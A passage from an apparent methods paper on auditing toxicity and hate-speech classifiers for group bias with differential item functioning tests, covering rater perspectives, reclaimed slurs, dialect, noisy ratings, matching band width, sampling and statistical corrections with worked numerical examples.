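The test doesn't support Sang and Stanton's conclusion that older and younger people express different beliefs about such content. It shows that one age group's answers are more scattered around the model's predictions, but not that the groups give different average answers at the same level of perceived hatefulness. It also doesn't show that the intercepts are equal, because only 27 raters were in the older group and the test could easily have missed a real difference. The study tested age and personality,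 but not race or gender.

The language models described earlier provide clearer evidence of unequal intercepts. Sachdeva and Boudol found that a model's severity on a question differed significantly from its overall severity in 30 of the 90 model-question pairs. The same answer to a question can therefore imply a different level of hatefulness when it comes from a language model.

A bias audit would compare groups of comments rather than groups of raters, testing whether the questions have the same loadings and intercepts for comments about gay people as for comments about Christians. Two posts are far too few for this, but the Berkeley corpus has ten questions and thousands of comments about different groups. Even then, the test could detect only questions that behave differently from the others, not a bias that all ten share.

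### A second trait

Test theorists explain DIF by asking what else an item measures. In work published in 1992 and 1993, Ackerman, and Shealy and Stout, described how it arises when an item draws on a second trait besides the one it is meant to measure. For a toxicity rating, a simple version is

log odds of a "toxic" rating = θ + bη − δ,

where θ is the comment's toxicity, η (eta) is the second trait, b is how strongly raters respond to it, and δ is how toxic a comment must be before raters call it so. DIF requires two things. Raters must respond to the second trait, so b is not zero, and the two groups' comments must differ on that trait even when they are equally toxic.

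Suppose the second trait is the presence of a slur. At one level of toxicity, raters label 62 percent of comments with a slur toxic and 27 percent of comments without one. If 40 percent of the focal comments and 10 percent of the reference comments at that level contain a slur, raters will label 41 percent of the focal comments toxic and 30 percent of the reference comments, an odds ratio of 1.6. This difference can arise even if the raters don't know or care which group a comment belongs to. If slurs were equally common in both groups at that level, there would be no DIF, however strongly the raters reacted to them.

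Ratings of hate speech probably draw on more than two traits. Sang and Stanton found five factors in their raters' answers, including the encouragement of violence, fear or dislike of a group, and groundless accusation. Some of the factors were highly correlated, and data from two posts can't establish how many there are. But if abuse of immigrants usually expresses fear and abuse of women usually consists of insults, matching on one overall rating could pair comments that are toxic in different ways.

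### Reclaimed slurs and dialect

DIF caused by a second trait is benign if the trait is part of what the ratings should measure, and adverse if it isn't. Whether the DIF in the slur example is benign depends on whether the word itself makes a comment toxic or only the hostility behind it does.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs, used against Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and recruited 21 raters from those groups. For each post, the raters said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if the author belonged to the targeted group, and whether they would want this if the author did not.

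They then compared the share of raters who wanted a report with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For posts with the anti-Black slur, the average gap was 0.42 when raters assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed an outsider, so Perspective's scores were much closer to the raters' judgments of outsiders. For the anti-LGBTQ+ slur the gaps were almost equal, and for the slur against women the scores were slightly closer to the raters' judgments of women authors. The comparison assumes that a score of 0.7 should mean that 70 percent of raters want a report, and it uses very few raters per slur.

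If toxicity depends partly on who wrote a post, two posts with identical text can differ in toxicity. A classifier that sees only the text must give them the same score, so it will flag some harmless posts by Black authors along with hostile posts by outsiders. But an auditor who matched posts on toxicity defined this way would break Suk and Han's rule that a fair attribute must not depend on a protected feature. If toxicity does not depend on the author's identity, the auditor can follow the rule, but the audit will not address the complaint of a Black user whose friendly post was removed.

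A possible compromise is to match on how the writer uses the slur instead of who the writer is. Chance and colleagues found that raters' decisions to report a post were associated with whether they thought the slur was derogatory and whether they thought the writer had aimed it at themselves. An auditor could treat these as features of the post, but people often can't judge them from the text. Agreement on whether a use was derogatory ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, even though all the raters belonged to the group that had reclaimed the slur.

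Dialect is an easier case than reclaimed slurs, because people who know exactly what a reclaimed slur means may still disagree about whether anyone should use it. Sap and colleagues reported that Perspective gave a toxicity score of 95 percent to "I saw his ass yesterday" and 6 percent to "I saw him yesterday". Speakers of African American English understand the first sentence as harmless. The second trait here is the presence of words that outsiders mistake for vulgarity or hostility. There is a good reason to exclude this trait from toxicity, because someone who objects to the sentence has misunderstood it and can learn what it means.

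Even so, Jigsaw's definition of toxicity leaves some room to count a misunderstood comment as toxic, because a reader who misunderstands it may still leave the discussion. An auditor who went only by whether readers leave would have to count it, and would also have to decide whose departure matters.

### If there is no single true rating

Perspectivists would reject the "true status" rows in the invented case because they think toxicity depends on the reader as well as the comment, so there is no single true rating for biased raters to miss. Goyal and colleagues would like researchers to say according to whom a classifier performs best, and Chance and colleagues treat disagreement within a community as evidence of how people interpret slurs rather than as error. Averaging the ratings doesn't remove the dependence on readers, because the average changes with who happened to become a rater.

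A defender of DIF can reply that the procedures need only a rating to match comments on, which doesn't have to be the true one. The auditor can match on each rater group's ratings separately and report whether the result changes. The invented case illustrates this if its "benign" and "toxic" labels are taken to come from a second pool of raters. The classifier shows no DIF when comments are matched on the first pool's labels, but matching on the second pool's labels shows bias against the focal group, with an odds ratio of 2.3 among the comments that the second pool considers benign. Both results are correct, and neither depends on knowing the comments' true toxicity. When a group's members disagree, the auditor could match on the percentage who would find a comment toxic, which *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) treats as the quantity to estimate.

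Every pool of raters has to rate the same comments from both groups. If gay raters judged only the comments about gay people and Christian raters only those about Christians, a difference in strictness between the pools would look like a difference between the comments. Suvarna and colleagues collected ratings from a different in-group for each target group, so comparisons between target groups based on their in-group ratings have this problem. The data from Goyal and colleagues avoid it because all three pools rated all 25,500 comments. These data are public, so an auditor could use them now to run this analysis on any classifier, though with five ratings per pool the matching would be imprecise.

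If the classifier shows similar DIF whichever pool supplies the ratings, people can act on the result without first deciding whose ratings are best. Finding no DIF with any pool is evidence only against biases that the pools don't share. For example, matching separately on Black and white raters' judgments might miss a bias against African American English, since Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' ratings of it.

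When the verdicts conflict, someone has to choose which group's ratings to use as the standard. Suvarna and colleagues used the target group's ratings and found that existing moderation systems agreed with them only 63.6 percent of the time on average. The argument for this choice is that members of the group bear the harm and know the context. But that doesn't settle which ratings to use when members disagree among themselves, or when a comment mentions two groups in conflict.

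It also doesn't follow from perspectivism alone. Raters with strongly racist beliefs have a distinct and fairly consistent perspective on anti-Black posts, but hardly anyone would let them set the standard for removing those posts. Excluding them requires a judgment about whose reactions should count, which can't be derived from the ratings. Websites may reasonably differ on that judgment. A newspaper might match on ratings from a cross-section of its readers, while a forum for gay teenagers might match on ratings from gay raters alone, so the same classifier could pass one audit and fail the other.

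## Whether the match is precise enough when groups differ in toxicity

Raters who treat both groups alike still make mistakes. If one group's comments are toxic more often than the other's, those mistakes alone can make a fair classifier look biased.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 focal comments, 400 of them toxic, and 1,000 reference comments, 100 of them toxic. One rater labels every comment and is right 80 percent of the time, regardless of the comment's group or whether it is toxic. The classifier flags 90 percent of toxic comments and 5 percent of benign ones in both groups, so it has no DIF.

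| Rater's label | Reference: truly toxic | Focal: truly toxic | Reference: flagged | Focal: flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 of 260 (31%) | 320 of 440 (73%) | 81 of 260 (31%) | 294 of 440 (67%) | 4.5 |
| Not toxic | 20 of 740 (3%) | 80 of 560 (14%) | 54 of 740 (7%) | 96 of 560 (17%) | 2.6 |

The Mantel-Haenszel ratio is 3.5, or −2.9 on the delta scale, well within ETS's class C. Without matching, the ratio would be 4.1, so matching has removed little of the difference. An auditor who read the same numbers as error rates would also find a violation of separation.

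The cause is the difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group's comments that are toxic. The rater wrongly labels 180 of the 900 benign reference comments "toxic" and correctly labels only 80 toxic ones, so most reference comments with that label are benign. In the focal group, most comments labeled "toxic" are toxic. A "toxic" label from this rater multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and a "not toxic" label divides them by four. Before labeling, the odds are 2 to 3 in the focal group and 1 to 9 in the reference group, a ratio of six. Within each band, both groups' odds change by the same factor, so the ratio stays at six.

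A classifier that flagged comments at random would pass this audit. The fair classifier fails because it detects toxicity that the rater missed, and the focal comments contain more of that missed toxicity. Collecting more comments would only make the false finding of bias more statistically significant. If the groups had the same base rate of toxicity, the odds ratios would be 1 no matter how careless the rater was.

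The same errors can hide real bias. Suppose the focal comments are those that target a minority, and the classifier still catches 90 percent of toxic reference comments but only 35 percent of toxic focal ones. If it flags 5 percent of benign comments in both groups, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is 0.99, which indicates almost no bias even though the classifier misses about two thirds of the abuse aimed at the minority.

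### When an observed score is good enough

Psychometricians have the same problem with exams, because a total score is an imprecise measure of ability. Testers want to establish that there is no DIF among people with the same level of the trait, but they can only check for group differences among people with the same observed score. *On the Misuse of Manifest Variables in the Detection of Measurement Bias* (Meredith and Millsap, 1992) shows that these two conditions will often not be equivalent in practice unless the score is "Bayes sufficient" for the trait. Roughly, this means that once you know the score, the response you are studying gives no further information about the trait.

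The rater's label fails this condition badly. Of the focal comments that the rater labels not toxic, 14 percent are toxic, but among the ones the classifier flags, 75 percent are toxic. Meredith and Millsap conclude that a test using only observed variables can't, in general, establish either bias or its absence. In a companion paper, *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* (Millsap and Meredith, 1992), they reach the same conclusion about studies of whether test scores predict performance equally well for each group, so the problem isn't limited to DIF.

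Bayes sufficiency does hold under the Rasch model, and in long tests under certain conditions. A test with two questions, i and j, shows why the Rasch model is special. For a person of ability θ, the chance of getting only i right, divided by the chance of getting only j right, is

e^(θ − δᵢ) ÷ e^(θ − δⱼ) = e^(δⱼ − δᵢ).

Among people with exactly one correct answer, which question they got right depends only on how difficult the questions are, so it doesn't matter if one group is more able than the other.

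Matching on the total score works only if the total includes the question under study. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) starts from Holland and Thayer's proof that, under the Rasch model, a question without DIF satisfies the Mantel-Haenszel null hypothesis when the matching score includes that question. The result does not extend to test models in general. Under other models, if one group is more able and no question has DIF, the procedure will generally show DIF in favor of the more able group on some questions and the less able group on others. If the tester leaves the studied question out of the score, the false DIF always favors the more able group.

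When an auditor matches comments on human ratings, the matching score does not include the classifier's flag. Here, the "abler" group is the one whose comments are more toxic, and "favors" means more likely to flag. Zwick's result therefore predicts that imprecise ratings will make a fair classifier look biased against the group whose comments are more toxic.

If the auditor adds the classifier's flag back into the matching score, then with one label and one flag per comment, only the comments on which the rater and the classifier disagree affect the comparison. Among the focal comments, the classifier alone flags 96 and the rater alone labels 146 toxic. Among the reference comments, the classifier alone flags 54 and the rater alone labels 179 toxic. The odds ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.2. It doesn't fall to 1 because the Rasch model requires the rater and the classifier to respond equally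 sharply to toxicity, and here they don't. The classifier's odds of flagging a comment are 171 times as high when the comment is toxic, while the rater's odds of labeling it toxic are only 16 times as high. If the classifier were right 80 percent of the time, as the rater is, the ratio would be exactly 1.

### False alarms in simulated exams

Results from simulated exams are more reassuring than this example, largely because exams have many questions. Spray and Miller (1992) based the simulations in *Performance of the Mantel-Haenszel Statistic and the Standardized Difference in Proportions Correct* on a 40-question mathematics test with 500 examinees per group. The Mantel-Haenszel statistic classified more than 90 percent of questions correctly until the overlap between the groups' ability distributions fell to about 30 percent. They judged its performance acceptable with group averages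 as much as 1.5 to 2 standard deviations apart, but they tested only exams that were free of DIF on average.

*An Analytical Evaluation of Two Common-Odds Ratios as Population Indicators of DIF* (Pommerich, Spray and Parshall, 1995) removed sampling error by calculating the odds ratios that unlimited numbers of examinees would produce. On tests of 20, 40 and 80 questions without DIF, the average ratio was close to 1 in every condition. The ratios for individual questions spread further from 1 as the difference in ability between the groups grew, most of all on the 20-question tests. An audit of one classifier has only one "question", so such errors cannot average out. When Pommerich and colleagues gave one question real DIF against the focal group, its ratio moved toward 1 as the difference in ability grew, so a large difference can also conceal DIF.

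Other simulations disagree about how often false alarms occur, but the theory explains some of the disagreement. Magis and De Boeck (2014), in *Type I error inflation in DIF identification with Mantel-Haenszel*, produced excess false positives by giving the groups different abilities and letting discrimination vary across questions, which the Rasch model does not allow. Riley, using methods common in Rasch analysis, found false-positive rates generally within 5 percent despite large differences in ability. *Performance of the Mantel-Haenszel and simultaneous item bias procedures*, which covers 1,296 conditions, also reports that Mantel-Haenszel stayed within the nominal rate. These results offer little reassurance to an auditor with one label per comment. Magis and De Boeck found that methods that look for outlying questions resist the inflation, but these methods need a whole test to compare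 against.

*Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact* (DeMars, 2010) describes a separate source of false DIF. On a multiple-choice exam, even the weakest examinees sometimes guess correctly, but an ordinary logistic curve falls toward zero. If the groups differ greatly in ability, the curve's poor fit at low ability can look like DIF. A classifier that flags a few percent of the mildest comments, perhaps because of a misread word, would cause the same problem in a logistic regression, even with perfect toxicity ratings.

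### Wide bands

Matching can also be imprecise because the auditor puts unlike comments in the same band. Suk and Han recommend the Mantel-Haenszel test partly because, they say, its control of false positives doesn't depend on how the auditor defines the bands, as long as they don't overlap. In their simulation without DAF, the test gave false positives in 4.1 percent of samples with 20 bands, 5.2 percent with nine and 5.5 percent with five. But the groups in that simulation hardly differed on the fair attribute, so an auditor could have used any bands, or none, without causing many more false positives.

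The claim fails when the groups do differ. Suppose toxicity has four levels, raters measure it perfectly, and the classifier flags the same share of both groups at each level:

| Toxicity level | Reference comments | Focal comments | Share flagged in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 200 | 20% |
| 3 | 150 | 300 | 50% |
| 4 | 50 | 300 | 80% |

With four bands, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is 1. If the auditor merges levels 1 and 2, and levels 3 and 4, the focal comments in each wide band are more toxic on average than the reference comments. The ratio rises to 1.3, and with a single band it would be 3.1. The chi-square statistic for the two wide bands is 4.0, just above the 3.84 needed for significance, and it would be about 43 with ten times as many comments.

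In *The Effects of Score Group Width on the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, Clauser and colleagues (1994) tested the effect of merging score groups on simulated exams. Merging caused very few false positives when the examinee groups had equal ability, but substantially more when their abilities differed. Clauser and colleagues therefore questioned earlier advice that four score groups are enough.

Narrower bands are not always better. Donoghue and Allen (1993), in *Thin Versus Thick Matching in the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting DIF*, got very poor results on tests of only five or ten questions when every score had its own band. These results tended to show false DIF against the reference group. The best ways of merging scores did better. Socha, DeMars and colleagues (2015), in *DIF detection with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure*, call the evidence on band width inconclusive and recommend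 a band for every score, combined with purification, whenever feasible. An auditor can try several widths. If the odds ratio keeps shrinking as the bands get narrower, a likely reason is that the groups differ in toxicity within the wider bands.

Suk and Han's statement holds for a fair attribute with a few distinct values, such as a comment's policy category or whether it contains a threat, if each value has its own band. It doesn't always hold for a continuous attribute, such as an average rating or a position on a hate speech scale, once the auditor cuts it into ranges.

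Even giving each value its own band is not enough if the recorded attribute is only a rough measure of what justifies the decision. In the kindergarten study, for example, the algorithm also used teachers' ratings of literacy and mathematics, which probably contain information about achievement that the matching tests missed. If the groups differed in achievement, some of the DAF that Suk and Han found could have arisen in the same way as the false DIF in the noisy-rater example. A school whose rule refers to the test scores themselves would not have this problem, because the scores would be the fair attribute rather than an estimate of it.

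### How the auditor collects the comments

Toxic comments are rare, so auditors seldom use a random sample. Some ways of finding more toxic comments widen the difference in base rates. Suppose the auditor in the noisy-rater example collects focal comments by searching for words common in abuse, which raises the toxic share of those comments from 40 to 70 percent. Even if the search affects nothing else, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio for the fair classifier rises from 3.5 to 8.5.

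Balancing the sample by label, as Hartmann and colleagues did, doesn't fix this. In the noisy-rater example, it would make toxic labels equally common in both groups, but 73 percent of the focal comments labeled toxic would still be toxic, compared with 31 percent of the reference ones. The ratio would rise slightly, to 3.8.

Choosing comments by the classifier's own decisions need not change the odds ratio within each band. If the auditor takes every flagged comment and a random tenth of the unflagged ones from both groups, the sampling multiplies both groups' odds of a flag by ten, so their ratio stays the same. Researchers who study a rare disease rely on the same property when they include every patient but only a few healthy people.

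Choosing comments by score is different, because comments above a cutoff are not a random sample. Suppose a website flags comments that score above 0.8, and the audit set contains only those above 0.5. In one toxicity band, the classifier flags 20 of 100 comments from each group, so its decisions show no DIF. But 40 of the unflagged focal comments score above 0.5, compared with 20 of the unflagged reference comments. In the audit set, the classifier has therefore flagged 20 of 60 focal comments and 20 of 40 reference comments, and the resulting odds ratio of 0.5 makes it appear to favor the focal group.

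Moderation can leave an auditor with few comments to compare. If a website's classifier rejects comments automatically, the auditor needs access to the rejected comments as well as the published ones. Human moderators can cause a subtler problem by removing one group's worst comments more thoroughly than the other's. In the earlier three-band example, the high band had 50 comments from each group. If moderators had already removed 45 of the focal ones, the band's weight in the Mantel-Haenszel ratio would fall by about four fifths, and a single comment would change the band's focal flag rate by 20 percentage points. The audit would then provide little evidence about severe abuse, even with thousands of comments in the lower bands.

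### Correcting for imprecise ratings

The cheapest remedy is a sensitivity analysis, in which the auditor assumes a level of rater accuracy and works out what the true counts would have been. If raters are right with probability p in both directions, and label t of n comments toxic, the estimated number of truly toxic comments is

(t − (1 − p)n) ÷ (2p − 1).

The auditor applies this separately to the flagged and unflagged comments in each group. In the noisy-rater example, the classifier flags 390 focal comments, 294 of which have the label "toxic". With p = 0.8, the estimate is (294 − 78) ÷ 0.6 = 360, which is the correct number. Repeating the calculation with other values of p shows how much the verdict depends on the assumption:

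| Assumed rater accuracy | Corrected Mantel-Haenszel ratio |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 3.0 |
| 85% | 2.4 |
| 82% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.0 |

Rater accuracy can't be below about 79 percent here, because that would imply a negative number of toxic comments among the unflagged reference comments. But the steep drop between 85 and 80 percent means that a rough guess at accuracy isn't enough. A second rater can help narrow it down. Two raters who are each right 80 percent of the time, and who err independently, will agree on 68 percent of comments, compared with 74.5 percent if each is right 85 percent of the time. About 500 comments rated twice would usually be enough to tell these cases apart, but telling 80 from 82 percent would take about 3,000. The correction also assumes that the raters' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, which is doubtful if the classifier learned from similar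 raters and misreads the same comments.

Another inexpensive remedy comes from SIBTEST, the "simultaneous item bias test", which corrects the matching score before comparing the groups. Its original version used a linear regression. The idea is that an unusually high score is probably partly luck, so the best estimate of the true score lies closer to the group's average:

estimated true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average).

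Suppose toxicity ratings run from 0 to 100 with a reliability of 0.7, and average 40 for focal comments and 20 for reference comments. A comment rated 50 has an estimated true toxicity of 47 if it is focal and 41 if it is reference. Matching on the raw rating would therefore compare comments whose true toxicity differs by about 6 points.

*Modification of the Mantel-Haenszel and Logistic Regression DIF Procedures* adds SIBTEST's corrections to both procedures. The corrections reduced the excess false positives for Mantel-Haenszel and for the logistic-regression test of uniform DIF, but not for the test of nonuniform DIF. They also made the estimated delta more accurate when samples and group differences were large. The study of 1,296 conditions found that SIBTEST's own false-positive rate was slightly higher than expected, but that it detected DIF better than Mantel-Haenszel when the groups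 differed in ability.

The correction treats a comment's group as evidence of its toxicity, which would be objectionable in a rule for removing comments but is reasonable in an audit of many comments. It also uses group averages that come from the raters. If the raters exaggerate the focal group's toxicity, the correction will make biased flags look justified.

Hiring more raters costs more, but requires fewer statistical assumptions. If each rater is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority's verdict improves as follows:

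| Raters per comment | Majority correct | Odds ratio, labeled toxic | Odds ratio, labeled not toxic | Mantel-Haenszel ratio | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | −2.9 |
| 3 | 90% | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 | −2.4 |
| 5 | 94% | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −1.9 |
| 9 | 98% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.9 |

The false odds ratio shrinks slowly as raters are added. With five raters it is still as large as the 2.1 in the three-band example, and even labels 99 percent accurate would leave a ratio of 1.3. With nine raters, the delta finally falls into ETS's negligible class. Going from one rater to nine for these 2,000 comments would cost about $4,300 at the Berkeley project's rate of $7 for 26 comments, though that rate was for answering ten questions about each comment.

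Matching on the number of "toxic" votes from the five raters, instead of on their majority verdict, lowers the ratio slightly, from 2.2 to 2.0. Most of the remaining error is in the split votes. A three-to-two vote is no more informative than a single rater's label, because four of the five votes cancel out, and the odds ratios in the two bands with such votes are again 4.5 and 2.6. Among unanimous comments, the odds ratios are 1.1 or less. Auditing only the unanimous comments would therefore remove most of the false DIF, but it would also exclude the borderline comments, where a real bias is likely to change the most decisions.

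In practice, raters' errors are correlated because some comments mislead nearly everyone, so extra raters will help less than the table suggests. If every rater misjudged the same fifth of comments, nine raters would be no better than one.

Latent-variable matching is usually the most expensive remedy, because it works best with several raters and several questions per comment. The auditor fits one statistical model to both the ratings and the flags, and tests whether a single curve relates toxicity to the chance of a flag in both groups. The model has to let the groups have different distributions of toxicity. If it assumes a common average, it will pull both groups' estimates toward that average and recreate the false DIF.

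Matching comments on their Berkeley hate speech scale scores, which have a reliability of 0.94, would be much better than matching on one rater's label. By the regression formula, if two groups' comments differed in toxicity by one logit on average, comments with the same score would still differ by only about 0.06 logits on average. For a classifier that followed the Rasch model, this difference would produce an odds ratio of about 1.06 even without differential item functioning. However, matching on the scale would depend more on the model. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning*, a study of a Saudi admission test, cites earlier research in which Mantel-Haenszel had consistently better false-positive rates in large samples than methods based on latent-variable models, which needed a correctly specified model and an allowance for group differences.
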